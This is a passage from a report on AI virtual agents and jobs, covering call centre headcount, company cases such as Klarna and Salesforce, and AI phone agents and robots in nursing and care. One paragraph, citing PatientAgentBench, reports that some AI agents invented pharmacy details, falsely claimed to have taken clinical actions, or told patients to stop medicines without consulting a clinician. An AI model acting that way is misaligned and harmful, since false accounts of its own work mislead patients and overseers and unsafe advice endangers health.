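The speed of the change also mattered. With 40 per cent of operators leaving each year, a company that stopped hiring three years before a switch would have kept about 22 of every 100, if all were equally likely to leave. That is close to the number it needed afterwards, so it could have made nearly the whole cut without dismissing anyone. But it had to staff the switchboard in full until the day of the switch, and the women most likely to leave were young ones who had just arrived, so the dismissals fell on women who had meant to stay.

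Young people could adapt more easily. In the German areas with the most robots, more of them chose university over vocational training, and many began their careers in services instead of factories. Dauth and colleagues think these young workers may end up better off, although they lost access to a kind of job that had served their parents well.

This adjustment depends on employers who are hiring. Employment among young women did fall after the telephone company switched to dial in the American cities that the Great Depression hit hardest in its first years, and it fell more where the slump was worse. Displacement also seemed to outweigh new work in cities that depended on manufacturing, where most of the jobs went to men.

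## Call centre employment since 2022

Call centre employment grew for more than a decade while telephone menus and websites spread, and then began to fall. Revelio Labs, a company that sells workforce data, estimates that worldwide headcount has fallen 5.3 per cent since December 2023. Of its 70 quarter-end readings since 2009, only the latest eight were lower than a year earlier, and the most recent of these annual falls was the steepest. If the series starts in March 2009, it runs to June 2026 and the first annual fall came in September 2024.

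That is a decline of about 2 per cent a year. If the headcount covers roughly the same 15 to 17 million people as the market research estimates do, between 800,000 and 900,000 jobs have gone.

### What the headcount measures

No government counts call centre workers worldwide. Revelio builds its workforce figures largely from the career profiles that people post online, and adjusts them for countries and occupations where fewer people have one. This gives a consistent series across many countries, but job losses can show up late in the data because people often delay updating their profiles or leave an old job listed until they find a new one. The figures also depend most on the adjustments in poorer countries, where many call centre workers have no profile. The direction of the trend is therefore more reliable than the exact figure of 5.3 per cent.

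The decline began in rich countries. In middle-income countries, call centre headcount moved with other office and administrative jobs until the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Since then, it has stalled or fallen while the other office jobs have kept growing. A general slump would have hit both groups, so it is an unlikely cause. But the comparison doesn't show that virtual agents are the cause, because anything that affected only call centres would produce the same gap.

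Most people who leave call centres in these countries do not move into the office jobs that are growing. Of those who moved to another job, 10.8 per cent went into technical support, software and data, or "customer success" (helping business clients get more from a product), where median pay was 7 to 13 per cent higher. Half took other service, sales or office jobs, which usually paid worse, and about two in five went into some other kind of work. Many of these people chose to leave, so the figures include ordinary career moves as well as moves by workers who lost their jobs.

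The losses matter more in poorer countries than one would expect from their number. According to an International Labour Organization working paper cited by Revelio Labs, the jobs most exposed to automation make up a small share of employment in lower-income countries but include many of the entry-level office jobs through which women and young people get steady work.

### Growth in the Philippines

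Philippine contact centres and related business services added about 60,000 workers in 2025, a rise of 3.7 per cent, to reach 1.68 million, according to figures from the outsourcing industry's trade association reported in The Straits Times.

The world total could fall despite this growth, because the Philippines has only about a tenth of the world's call centre jobs. If there are 16 million jobs worldwide, 1.62 million of them in the Philippines, a 2 per cent fall in a year is a loss of 320,000 jobs. If the Philippines adds 60,000 jobs in that year, the other countries together must lose 380,000, or 2.6 per cent of their jobs, which is only slightly more than the worldwide fall of 2 per cent.

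The two sources also cover different jobs. The Philippine figure includes outsourced office work as well as calls, so growth in bookkeeping, for example, could hide a fall in the number of people answering telephones.

Some of the growth probably came from work moving to the Philippines from other countries. PITON-Global, which promotes Philippine call centres, estimates that the country's outsourcing revenue grew by about 5 per cent in 2025, against about 3 per cent for the industry worldwide. If that is right, revenue per Philippine worker rose by just over 1 per cent. A large productivity gain from AI would normally have raised it more, unless firms passed the gain on to clients through lower prices. The shift between countries also counts against Slok's comparison with coal.

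The industry once aimed to employ 2.5 million people by 2028, but its best case is now 2.14 million. The economist J.C. Punongbayan calculates in The Straits Times that the old target needed growth of 9.6 per cent a year and the new one needs about 4 per cent, close to the industry's growth in 2025. He therefore sees the change partly as correcting an overambitious plan. But he also points out that employment might have grown faster without AI, and that a firm can remove some jobs while adding others. This means that total employment is not enough to work out how many jobs agents have replaced.

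### American counts and projections

In the United States, employment of customer service representatives has fallen much faster than the Bureau of Labor Statistics expected.

| Start of projection | Jobs at the start | Jobs projected ten years later |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2,982,900 | 2,820,200 |
| 2024 | About 2,814,000 | 2,673,300 |

By 2024 the number of jobs was already slightly below the level projected for 2032, and in 2025 it was 2,666,000, below the level projected for 2034. The occupation lost about 317,000 jobs, or 11 per cent, in three years, whereas the Bureau had expected it to lose 162,700 in ten. The Bureau revises its methods between editions, which may explain some of the difference. The occupation is also shrinking while the economy grows. Contact Center Pipeline (2025), a trade magazine, reported that the Bureau expected total US employment to rise by 3.1 per cent between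 2024 and 2034.

Estimates of the fall differ. Lewis, in *The Contact Center Workforce Just Hit Its 2034 Forecast, Nine Years Early*, written for a seller of voice agents, quotes a CMP Research count of 2,595,750 for 2025 and a loss of more than 218,000 jobs in a single year. The loss equals the 2024 starting figure in the Bureau's projections minus CMP's count. Those projections include self-employed people, but the Bureau's survey of employers does not. If CMP took its count from the survey, part of the 218,000 comes from this difference in definition. The official figures for 2024 and 2025 show a loss of about 148,000. Contact Center Pipeline (2026) cites official figures of 2,859,000 for 2023 and 2,753,000 for the latest count, a fall of less than 4 per cent.

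Forrester's *How AI Impacts The Customer Service Job Market* reports that customer service vacancies on the job site Indeed are also down, to about 10 per cent below their pre-pandemic level, while vacancies in general are above theirs. Pay growth in customer service has stalled since May 2025. Employers who are short of applicants usually advertise more and offer higher pay, so the occupation is more likely shrinking because employers want fewer workers.

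### What service managers report

Gartner surveyed 275 customer service leaders for results that it published in November 2026. Gibson (2026), in *AI’s effect on customer service headcount*, gives the main findings:

- 21 per cent said that their organisation had reduced its number of human agents because of AI. The average reduction was 16.7 per cent of the workforce over 18 months.
- 45 per cent reported a hiring freeze, and 20 per cent used forced reductions.
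- 39 per cent were moving agents to other parts of the business, and 71 per cent were moving them to different roles within customer service.
- 7 per cent had rehired people after an earlier reduction, and another 11 per cent planned to do so within 18 months.

If all the organisations were the same size and the other 79 per cent kept their numbers steady, AI would have removed 0.21 × 16.7, or about 3.5 per cent, of the surveyed jobs in 18 months. The true figure could be higher, because large employers tend to automate first and because a manager whose team shrinks during a hiring freeze may not count this as a reduction "because of AI".

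The share of organisations that had cut jobs was almost the same as a year earlier, when 20 per cent of 321 leaders told Gartner that AI had reduced their number of human agents. This is surprising, because virtual agents improved a great deal in that year. But the surveys could easily have missed a moderate increase. The later one had 275 respondents, which gives a margin of error of about five percentage points either way, and Gartner may not have asked the same organisations both times.

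Only a small share of the whole sample has rehired, but if all of those organisations were among the 21 per cent that cut staff because of AI, a third of that group has already brought some people back. They may still have fewer staff than before the cuts. Kathy Ross of Gartner blames managers who cut staff based on what they expected AI to do. When the agent failed to handle the work, the remaining staff could not make up the difference. Gartner sells advice on avoiding this kind of mistake.

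### Shrinking without dismissals

Hiring freezes reduce call centre staff quickly because so many people leave. Contact Center Pipeline puts annual turnover in American contact centres at 30 to 45 per cent, and estimates that employers must fill more than 750,000 positions a year just to replace leavers.

Let *d* be the share of workers who leave in a year and *k* the share of leavers whom the employer replaces. After *t* years, the workforce is

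(1 − *d*(1 − *k*))ᵗ

times its original size. With turnover of 30 per cent and no replacements, a centre of 1,000 people would have 700 after one year and 490 after two. To make the average cut in Gartner's survey, 16.7 per cent in 18 months, the same centre would need to leave only about two in five vacancies unfilled.

The occupation as a whole lost an average of about 106,000 jobs a year in the United States between 2022 and 2025. If turnover elsewhere in the occupation is as high as in contact centres, at least 800,000 people leave such jobs each year, and employers could have made the whole reduction by not replacing roughly one leaver in eight.

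Attrition explains how employment can fall by a tenth with few mass dismissals. In Gartner's earlier survey, 63 per cent of leaders were reducing frontline staff gradually through attrition, while 31 per cent had laid off staff because of AI or planned to by early 2027 (Gartner, 2026).

Attrition hurts existing workers as well as people looking for a first job. Much of the turnover is people leaving one call centre for another, and they find fewer openings when every centre has stopped hiring. As vacancies become scarce, workers are also likely to stay where they are, which lowers *d* and slows the reduction. An employer who wants to keep cutting staff at the same rate may then have to dismiss people.

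### Klarna

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the usual example of both the promise of virtual agents and the mistake of relying on them too much. It launched a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology in early 2024. By August it had cut hundreds of jobs, expected to cut more, and said the chatbot was doing the work of 700 employees, according to Reuters' *Sweden's Klarna says AI chatbots help shrink headcount* (2024).

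In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted that focusing too much on cost had led to "lower quality". Fortune (2025) reported that the company would hire freelance agents but keep leaving other vacancies unfilled. The freelancers work from home and, like Uber drivers, log in when they want to work. According to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*, Siemiatkowski hoped they would eventually replace the few thousand agents Klarna used through outsourcing firms. Because the new agents would mainly replace other people, the change was less of a retreat from AI than many headlines suggested. By early 2026 Klarna was recruiting some of its most enthusiastic customers for this work.

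Klarna's chatbot has kept growing, and in late 2025 the company credited it with doing the work of 853 full-time agents and saving $60 million. Yet Klarna's customer service and operations costs rose from $42 million in the third quarter of 2024 to $50 million in the third quarter of 2025 (Customer Experience Dive, 2025), and from $51 million in the second quarter of 2025 to $58 million in the second quarter of 2026 (Klarna, 2026).

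Klarna's revenue grew by 27 per cent over the year, so the cost fell from about 6.2 to 5.6 per cent of revenue. But the number of active customers grew by only 8 per cent, so the cost per customer rose by about 5 per cent. Customers now use Klarna for more of their spending, so each has more reasons to get in touch. The figure also covers operations other than customer service. The results are consistent with the agent saving a good deal of money, but they show that service costs can rise even when a company automates most enquiries.

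Klarna had more than 7,000 employees in 2022 and has about 3,000 now. Munis (2026) reports in *Klarna's CEO agrees with Dario Amodei* that the chief executive, Siemiatkowski, expects fewer than 2,000 by 2030 without layoffs, because about 20 per cent of staff leave each year. At that rate, a company of 7,000 that hired nobody for four years would have about 2,900 people left, so attrition alone could explain nearly all of the fall. Klarna could shrink from 3,000 to 2,000 over the next four years while replacing about half of those who leave.

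Mitchell (2026), in *Klarna Recruits Its Own Customers as Service Reps*, reports Siemiatkowski's claim that nobody at Klarna lost a job, because the company reduced its outsourcing and did not replace people who left, but Customer Experience Dive describes layoffs. Even if Siemiatkowski is right about Klarna's own staff, the outsourcing firms lost work, and their employees may have lost jobs that Klarna's headcount would not include.

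### Salesforce and Uber

Salesforce made a larger and quicker cut. Rogelberg reports that in September 2025 its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said the company had removed 4,000 customer service roles, leaving 5,000 people to share the work with AI agents. The cut was 44 per cent of the support staff, far above the average in Gartner's survey. Benioff's stated reason was "I need less heads." Salesforce sells virtual agents, so the announcement also advertised its product. The September 2025 figures don't show whether Salesforce later needed more people, or how many of the 4,000 moved to other jobs in the company.

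Uber's case shows that it can be hard to tell what a company means when it attributes job cuts to AI. In July 2026 Uber cut 10 per cent of the jobs in its customer service division and, for the first time, named AI as a reason. The Next Web's *Uber cuts 10% of customer-service jobs* (2026) quotes an internal memo in which the organisation is described as "too complex and siloed" and an effective organisation as necessary "to layer AI on". The memo thus describes a company preparing for AI, and gives no figure for the customer contacts that virtual agents had already taken over. Uber does not publish the size of the division, so the number of people affected is unknown.

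Six weeks later Uber announced that it would cut 10 per cent of its workforce, or roughly 3,400 jobs according to CBS News' *Uber to shed 10% of workers* (2026). This time the company gave management layers and small teams as the reason and did not mention AI as a cause, according to Axios' *Uber to cut 10% of workforce* (2026). Uber might well have made some of the July cuts without AI, since it was about to cut a tenth of its jobs anyway. In both rounds it also told remote workers to move near an office. Some will probably leave instead, which would shrink the workforce further without adding to the announced layoffs.

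### Other explanations for the decline

Companies hired many service workers during the pandemic, when shopping and banking moved online, and some of the later fall could be a return to normal. This explanation fits 2022 and 2023 better than the years since. Worldwide headcount kept rising until the end of 2023, and the declines have grown steeper. A correction should fade as companies get back to the size they want. American vacancies have also dropped below their pre-pandemic level.

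Weak demand may have played a part in particular industries, since a retailer with fewer orders gets fewer calls. But other office jobs grew in the same middle-income countries, and so did total American employment, which is evidence against a general shortage of demand.

Offshoring is a strong explanation for losses in rich countries, where the decline began. A bank that moves 1,000 jobs from Ohio to Manila lowers American employment and raises Philippine employment, even if it uses no virtual agents. But offshoring should leave the world total about the same, so it cannot by itself explain a worldwide fall. It could make employment appear to fall worldwide if the work went to countries where few workers have online profiles and the adjustment for this was too small.

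Work also moves from one offshore country to another. Jamaica's outsourcing industry shrank from 60,000 jobs to 40,000 in about two years, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *20,000 outsourcing jobs lost, but AI not to blame, say experts* (2026). Yoni Epstein, who heads the industry association, blamed low productivity, a hurricane in October 2025 and a shortage of people looking for work, and ruled out AI. His predecessor said that large international companies had moved jobs to countries with better incentives. Both explanations are plausible for a small country with strong competitors. But Epstein runs an outsourcing company and wants clients to return, which gives him a reason to play down a cause that Jamaica could do nothing about. The industry's earnings fell by 10 per cent in 2025, much less than employment, so the remaining firms may be earning more per worker. Perhaps the simplest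 work left the country or software took over some of it, or perhaps the two figures merely cover different periods.

The timing gives mixed support to AI as a cause. According to *신입사원·콜센터가 위험하다"···AI가 바꾼 선진국 고용 지형도* (이, 2026), a Korean news report, Goldman Sachs found slower job growth since the second half of 2022 in industries highly exposed to AI, including call centres, with the clearest effect in Germany, Australia and the United States. Virtual agents can hardly have caused the start of that slowdown, because ChatGPT came out only at the end of November 2022, and in Alibaba's experiment of August 2024 the agent finished about 2 per cent of chats alone. Employers can stop hiring because of what they expect AI to do, but even that takes time.

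AI agents are a better explanation for what has happened since 2024. The decline has deepened as they have improved, call centres have fallen behind other office work, and a fifth of service leaders say they have cut jobs because of AI. Gartner's survey implies a loss of about 3.5 per cent in 18 months, which is roughly as large as the worldwide decline over the same length of time. The match is partly luck, since the survey does not represent every country or size of firm, but it makes it reasonable to think that AI is one of the main causes of the recent losses. The large outsourcing firms expect further losses. TP, one of the biggest, is aiming for annual savings of €150 million to €170 million from AI and other cost cuts, and the head of its competitor TaskUs has said that AI agents could lower the cost of customer support by 25 to 50 per cent, as Revelio Labs reports.

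### Proposals to bring calls back to the United States

American politicians have concentrated on jobs that move abroad. The Straits Times names two threats to Philippine hiring: the Keep Call Centers in America Bill, which has bipartisan support, and proposals from the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone and cable companies, to bring call centre work back to the United States.

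The bill, which two senators introduced in 2025, would require companies to notify the government before moving a call centre abroad, and would deny federal grants and loans to those that move one. Companies would also have to tell customers where the person helping them is, or that they are dealing with AI, and customers could ask for a transfer to a person in the United States. The FCC's authority is narrower, so its rules would probably matter most for the companies it regulates and have little effect on a bank or an airline.

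Such measures can affect employment before they become law. Punongbayan warns that clients may put off expanding in the Philippines until they know what the rules will be. A slowdown there in 2027 would therefore be poor evidence about AI's effect on jobs unless researchers could separate it from the effect of the proposed rules.

Limits on offshoring could also speed up automation. In the earlier example, a contact costs $3 with an offshore worker, $6 with an American worker and $3.60 with a virtual agent backed by American workers. A company that can use offshore workers has no reason to pay $3.60. If the law makes offshore work impractical, the company has to choose between $6 and $3.60, and will probably buy the agent. It would then hire about 47 American workers for every 100 it would otherwise have needed.

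A right to speak to a person would protect more of the jobs. Gartner expects such rules to increase the number of contacts that workers handle by 30 per cent. With that increase, the company would need about 61 workers instead of 47, and the virtual agent would still be worth buying.

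## Nursing and care work

Unlike call centre workers, nurses and care aides often give physical care while they talk. A virtual agent can take over only part of their work, so the effect on jobs depends on whether employers use the saved time to provide more care or to employ fewer people.

### How nurses and aides spend a shift

In time-and-motion studies, an observer follows a worker and records each activity. In *Identification of care tasks for the use of wearable transfer support robots*, observers followed Japanese care workers through whole day shifts and gave each minute a code. The codes covered bathing, lifting, feeding and helping people to the toilet, as well as record-keeping, patrols and robot maintenance.

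| Kind of work | Nurse | Care aide | What a virtual agent can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking and teaching | Explaining medicines | Chatting, giving reminders | Much of it |
| Monitoring | Checking for complications | Noticing that a client eats less | Ask about symptoms |
| Records | Writing notes | Logging a visit | Most of it, with a person checking |
| Judgement | Deciding when to call a doctor | Deciding whether a fall is serious | Recommend a decision |
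| Physical care | Injecting, dressing wounds | Bathing, dressing, cooking | Nothing |

Conversation and physical care overlap in nursing. A nurse changing a dressing can ask about pain and look for infection at the same time, so a virtual agent that asked about the pain would save almost no time. Virtual agents save the most time when the conversation is the whole task, as in a follow-up call.

Hospital nurses spend 27 to 32 per cent of their time on direct care, according to recent studies cited in *Recognising and responding to clinical deterioration in acute hospitals*. The share depends on how direct care is defined. *Nursing Workload and Optimal Staffing in Medical and Surgical Wards* counted only face-to-face contact and found a share close to the 20 to 25 per cent reported in some earlier studies, while broader definitions give up to 54 per cent.

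Much of the remaining work is physical or happens between colleagues, so software could not do all of it. *Potential of Assistive Robots in Clinical Nursing* cites an estimate that nurses spend 10.5 per cent of their time moving patients, food and medicines around the building. Documentation is better suited to software. A study in Wales found that it took 10.6 per cent of nurses' time, excluding some notes that the researchers counted under other headings. Halving that time would save about 25 minutes in an eight-hour shift.

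### From Louise to automated telephone calls

In the late 2000s Timothy Bickmore, a computer scientist at Northeastern University in Boston, built an animated nurse called Louise, who explained discharge instructions to patients on a screen beside the bed. According to Northeastern University, hospital staff spent less than eight minutes on average explaining these instructions. Brian Jack, a physician at Boston Medical Center, estimated that nearly 20 per cent of patients came back within a month because they had not understood how to look after themselves. He estimated that going over the instructions more thoroughly could prevent nearly 30 per cent of those returns, which would be about six in every hundred patients discharged.

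In early tests, most patients who had trouble understanding medical information said they would rather hear it from the agent, Louise, than from a doctor or nurse, and they liked having as much time as they needed. Louise took little work away from nurses because they had never had that much time to give. Baker, Magee and Smith (2019) report in *Understanding Nursing Workflow for Inpatient Education Delivery* that nurses and their assistants are usually responsible for teaching patients about diabetes but still often have no time to do it.

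Most virtual agents for patients today work by telephone and have no face. In *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale*, Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues (2026) describe one that has made more than ten million calls to patients and comes from their employer, Hippocratic AI. At WellSpan Health, a hospital group in Pennsylvania and Maryland, the agent held nearly two million conversations in 13 months. WellSpan's call centres had been so short of staff that they served only half of its primary care practices. With the agent, they served every practice, and the agent booked more than half of the appointments patients made by phone.

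The agent talked for about 850 hours a week, which Mukherjee and colleagues equate to 28 full-time workers. That assumes each worker talks for about 30 hours a week. Workers in ordinary American contact centres talk for only half their paid time, so the equivalent could be over 40. WellSpan handled twice the workload without hiring anyone, and Mukherjee and colleagues mention no dismissals. The jobs at stake were clerical rather than nursing jobs that WellSpan would otherwise have had to create.

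Reaching patients is harder when the virtual agent makes the call. WellSpan used one to call 11,000 women with normal mammogram results, but only 25 per cent completed the conversation. In a trial reported in *Artificial intelligence–enhanced management system for secondary prevention of coronary heart disease*, patients answered just under half of 5,498 automated calls. Someone still has to contact the patients the agent doesn't reach if the message is important.

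### Safety, acceptance and staff time

The Dutch trial of Dora, the agent that calls patients after cataract surgery, also tested the agent four weeks after the operation, when patients came in for an eye examination. As Wanten and colleagues report, Dora failed to flag four of 98 patients whose treatment had to change. Three of them had no symptoms, and clinicians found the inflammation only by looking into the eye with a special microscope. A nurse on the telephone would probably have missed it too. Patients gave Dora a lukewarm 3.19 out of 5 for usability. (Some of the authors work for Ufonia, which makes Dora.)

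Hippocratic AI says that its agent gives correct advice 99.9 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for human clinicians, but there is reason to doubt this comparison. In the company's main safety study, 6,527 clinicians held about 307,000 test conversations with the agent and flagged anything that worried them. The company's own nurses then reviewed the flags, and independent physicians judged the complicated cases. Any error that the clinician on the call missed would presumably have counted as correct advice. The company also classified nearly four-fifths of the human clinicians' errors as harmless.

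Independent tests suggest that safety depends heavily on the model. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), the strongest agents noticed dangers that a generic answer would miss, and one built on GPT-5.5 declined to provide a beta-blocker to a patient with asthma. Other agents invented details about pharmacies or claimed to have taken clinical actions they had not taken. An agent built on the open-weight model Qwen3-Next-80B told patients to stop taking medicines without advising them to check with a clinician.

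Trials with real patients have produced less favourable results than the company's figures. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) tested an agent that helps patients prepare for appointments. Clinicians who did not know which version each patient had used gave ratings above 90 per cent for safety and appropriateness at every step. But when the agent was gathering background information, about one rating in 17 fell short of safe, compared with none in the control group, though the difference could be due to chance.

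A safe automated call may still do little for a patient's health. Trivedi, Laranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI Phone Calls to Support Patients With Atrial Fibrillation*, randomly assigned people in Sydney with an irregular heartbeat to automated calls or usual care. After six months, patients who received the calls scored 2.1 points higher on a 100-point quality-of-life scale, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 7.8 points lower to 12 points higher. The trial had recruited only 103 of the 385 patients it needed when another company bought the supplier and the calls stopped. The researchers switched to text messages and email, but a hospital that had dismissed the nurses who used to make such calls would have found it harder to replace the service.

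Patients seem to accept these agents on average, but their reactions vary widely. In *Application of Narrative and AI-Assisted Follow-Up After Voluntary Medical Male Circumcision*, average satisfaction was about the same with and without AI, but ratings varied more among patients whose follow-up used AI, and some disliked it.

Evidence on staff time is thinner. *Investigating the Impact of Automation on the Health Care Workforce*, a plan for a study of how Dora affects hospital staff, says Dora can reduce the number of patients who need a consultation with a clinician by up to 60 per cent. In the Dutch trial the equivalent figure was 41 per cent. Neither figure measures staff hours, and calls can also create work. In the heart disease trial, 86 per cent of patients in the AI-supported programme came to follow-up appointments, compared with 73 per cent of the others, so clinics had to see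 about 140 more patients per thousand.

### Companions and nurses on video

Companion agents for older people are mostly used when no paid worker would be there. Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues (2026), in *Robots and labor in the service sector*, cite suggestive evidence that care robots can improve older people's mood and reduce loneliness. They also cite a study in which communication robots made night shifts easier for care workers. Nursing staff tend to welcome help with heavy or indirect tasks but worry more about machines taking over companionship, feeding and bathing.

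Home care aides could lose work if whoever pays for care cuts their visits because a virtual companion already provides company. A companion could also help people stay at home longer, which would shift work from nursing homes to home care aides.

American hospitals also use the term "virtual nurse" for a human nurse who works by video. The nurse takes a medical history or explains discharge instructions over a screen in the patient's room, and a colleague on the ward provides the physical care. This still takes a nurse's time, though one nurse can cover several wards without walking between them. Separating the talking from the physical work could also make it easier for a hospital to give the talking to a virtual agent later.

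### Robots in Japanese nursing homes

The best employment evidence in care comes from Japan, where nursing homes adopted robots earlier than in most countries. Eggleston and colleagues studied 857 homes in 2017, and 26 per cent used at least one robot. The most common type detects when a resident has fallen or got out of bed. Others help workers lift residents or help residents walk and bathe.

Larger, better-managed homes buy more robots, but a home may also buy them because it can't find staff, so simply comparing homes with and without robots would be misleading. Eggleston and colleagues instead used differences in regional subsidies. From 2015, some of Japan's regional governments paid part of the price, typically half, up to about $1,000 per robot. Each region planned how many robots to subsidise, and homes in regions with bigger plans were more likely to have one.

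Suppose two regions are alike except that one subsidises robots, which raises the share of its homes using them from 20 to 30 per cent. If homes there have 2 per cent more staff on average, and the subsidy affects staffing only through robots, then the extra ten homes in every hundred account for the whole difference, so robots must have raised staffing in those homes by 20 per cent.

| Staff | Homes with robots, simple comparison | Estimate using subsidies |
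|---|---|---|
| All care workers | 4% more (unclear) | 32% more |
| All nurses | 7% more | 47% more |
| Care workers on regular contracts | 3% more (unclear) | 8% fewer (unclear) |
| Care workers on non-regular contracts | 8% more (unclear) | Nearly three times as many |

(The published increases of 28 per cent for care workers and 39 per cent for nurses are differences in logarithms. The table gives the equivalent percentages.)

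These effects look too large for equipment that is often just a sensor near a bed. In a region with an average-sized subsidy plan, the share of homes with robots was about nine percentage points higher than in a region with no plan, and homes had about 2.5 per cent more care workers. The method estimates the effect of robots by dividing the second figure by the first, which multiplies any unrelated difference in staffing between the regions by about eleven. Eggleston and colleagues found that regions with and without subsidies had similar labour markets, and accounted for other subsidies to recruit care workers. Their results are good evidence that robots did not cause large job losses, but the size of the gain is doubtful.

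All the growth came from non-regular workers, who have temporary or part-time contracts and fewer benefits. The survey did not record hours. If a home replaced one full-time worker with two part-timers, the number of workers would rise even if the amount of paid work stayed the same.

Care workers' monthly pay was almost identical in homes with and without robots. In about a third of homes, the manager called staff retention a problem, and robots reduced that share by 26 percentage points, although the confidence interval runs from 2 to 50 points. The effect on actual turnover was unclear. The effect on revenue was also unclear, probably because the homes were nearly full.

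In a later study, *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston followed nursing homes from 2020 to 2022. They found that employment rose with the number of robots, and that care workers shifted effort towards tasks that need a human touch. The effect sizes are more believable. According to the researchers' summary for the Cato Institute, doubling a home's monitoring robots was associated with 3 per cent more care staff, or about 1.2 people. Fewer workers also left. But ITIF's *Robot adoption in nursing homes is positively correlated with productivity* (2024) reports that the number of full-time care workers fell by 3 per cent, which again suggests a move towards part-time work.

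ITIF also reports 26 per cent fewer pressure ulcers (sores from lying in one position for too long), 7 per cent fewer falls at night, and less frequent use of restraints by staff. However, robots that help residents move around were associated with more falls. This study did not use the subsidies to isolate the effect of robots, so homes that were improving anyway could account for some of these results.

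### Why talking agents may affect jobs differently

Lifting robots reduce the strain on workers' backs and monitoring robots alert workers when to come, but both still require a worker. Robots like these make the job easier to stay in, and a care home with unfilled vacancies has more staff when fewer people quit. By contrast, a virtual agent that completes a follow-up call replaces the nurse for that entire call. Monitoring robots come closest to this kind of replacement, since 32 per cent of workers who had used them said in a government survey that they made fewer visits to residents' rooms.

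Communication robots are more similar to virtual agents, but only about 24 of the 857 homes had one, which is too few to say much about their effect on jobs.

The employers also differ. All the Japanese homes were non-profits that charged prices set by the government, and many had more applicants than beds, so they had little reason to cut staff. A company that answers medical calls for profit has more to gain from cutting staff. Its nurses can also serve distant patients if they hold the right licence, while a nursing home needs workers nearby.

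### Why care keeps getting more expensive

In the 1960s the American economist William Baumol explained why services such as care become more expensive compared with manufactured goods, an effect now called Baumol's cost disease. Playing a string quartet takes as many musicians and as much time as it did two centuries ago, while a factory worker now produces far more. Musicians' pay has to rise roughly in line with factory pay, or people would stop becoming musicians. A factory can pay higher wages out of its higher output, but an orchestra or a nursing home has to raise its prices.

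If output per hour grows at a rate *g* in the rest of the economy but stays the same in care, and wages grow at *g* everywhere, then after *t* years the price of care compared with other goods has risen by a factor of

(1 + *g*)ᵗ.

If the price of care rises 2 per cent a year, it doubles in 35 years. The number of care jobs can still grow. In an economy of 100 workers, 80 might make goods and 20 give care. If each goods worker's output doubles and people still want goods and care in the same proportions, 67 workers will make goods and 33 will give care. People will then have two-thirds more of both.

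Virtual agents could hold down the price of care for a while. If they took over a fifth of a care provider's work at almost no cost, leaving mostly physical care, the price would fall by 20 per cent and then start to climb again. If nothing else improved, it would be back at its old level after about 11 years.

### Shortages and unmet need

Japan is short of care workers even though it has more robots than most countries. Eggleston and colleagues cite an official estimate that the shortage will reach 570,000 by 2040. People aged 65 and over already make up 29 per cent of the population. In 2017 care workers earned an average of 965 yen an hour, only 7 per cent above the average minimum wage, for work that often causes back pain. Higher pay would attract more workers, so the shortage also depends on how much the government and the public are willing to spend.

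When an employer has vacancies, saving labour doesn't have to lead to job losses. A hospital with 100 nursing posts and ten vacancies could save 5 per cent of its nurses' time and still need every nurse it has.

Many people also get less care than they need. In the two nursing homes studied in *Time in Care for Older People Living in Nursing Homes*, staff spent about an hour a day on each resident's most basic needs. The study cites earlier research in which residents spent most of the day in bed, got little help with walking, and had untreated pain. On a ward with 20 residents, saving two hours of paperwork a day would free up six more minutes a day for each resident.

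Automated calls can also reach people nobody called before. In a bowel cancer screening programme described by Mukherjee and colleagues, a virtual agent spoke to patients in English or Spanish. Eighteen per cent of the Spanish speakers agreed to a home test, compared with 7 per cent of the English speakers. People who test positive need further examinations, which take more of clinicians' time.

### When saved time becomes thinner staffing

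Unmet need creates jobs only if someone pays for the extra care. The elasticity condition requires cheaper care to attract enough extra spending to offset the labour saved. Governments and insurers pay for much of the care provided, often from budgets that do not grow when care becomes more productive.

Suppose a care provider's budget grows by 2 per cent a year and wages grow by 3 per cent. The provider can then afford about 1 per cent fewer hours of work each year. A virtual agent that saves 5 per cent of staff time would make up for the lost hours for about five years. Over that time the workforce would shrink by about 5 per cent, possibly without any dismissals. Patients would see fewer staff and get no extra care from the saved time.

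Lower staffing can harm patients. Westbrook, Duffield and colleagues (2011), in *How much time do nurses have for patients?*, cite evidence that when nurses spend more time with patients, the patients do better and the nurses make fewer errors. A virtual agent that frees nurses from paperwork could increase that time, but only if the employer keeps the nurses.

Telephone triage, in which a nurse decides how urgently a caller needs help, is more exposed to virtual agents than bedside work. So is care coordination, which involves arranging appointments, tests and transfers. Both consist mainly of conversation and records. At the American health company Kaiser Permanente, the work already resembles that of a call centre. Seven current and former nurses said managers criticised people who often spent more than 15 minutes on a call, according to KVIA's *Nurses say technology is making their jobs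 and patient care worse* (2026).

The danger of mistakes protects triage nurses' jobs to some extent. Sending a shopper to the wrong department is annoying, but telling someone with a heart attack to wait until morning can be fatal. In *PatientAgentBench*, agents differed more on triage than on anything else, so a hospital can't assume that an agent that books appointments well will also judge well who needs an ambulance.

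A shortage of nurses does not always protect individual nurses from replacement. Hughes (2026), in *Bronx Hospital Laid Off 12 Nurses to Replace Them*, reports that a New York hospital dismissed 12 nurses in favour of an AI programme run by an outside company. The nurses accuse hospitals that sign such contracts of putting profits before patients. Twelve jobs are a tiny share of an occupation of 3.4 million.

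### Objections from nurses and laws on the title

Nurses object to the way employers use AI as well as to the loss of jobs. The Markup's *Kaiser nurses say surveillance of them is undermining healthcare* (2026) reports complaints that monitoring tools and AI put speed and savings ahead of safety. Twenter's *Kaiser nurses push back on AI monitoring of call times* (2026) points out that the nurses made these objections during contract talks. They therefore had a bargaining interest in objecting, but they could still be right, because a nurse who hurries a caller may miss a symptom.

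Nurses from the Massachusetts hospital group Mass General Brigham rallied outside an AI forum in September 2026 and called for investment in staff, two days before a vote on whether to authorise a strike (Kuchno, 2026, *MGB nurses rally outside AI forum ahead of strike vote*). In November, one of the group's hospitals, Brigham and Women's, reached a tentative deal with the union for about 4,000 nurses and averted an indefinite strike (ABC News, 2026, *Indefinite strike averted*).

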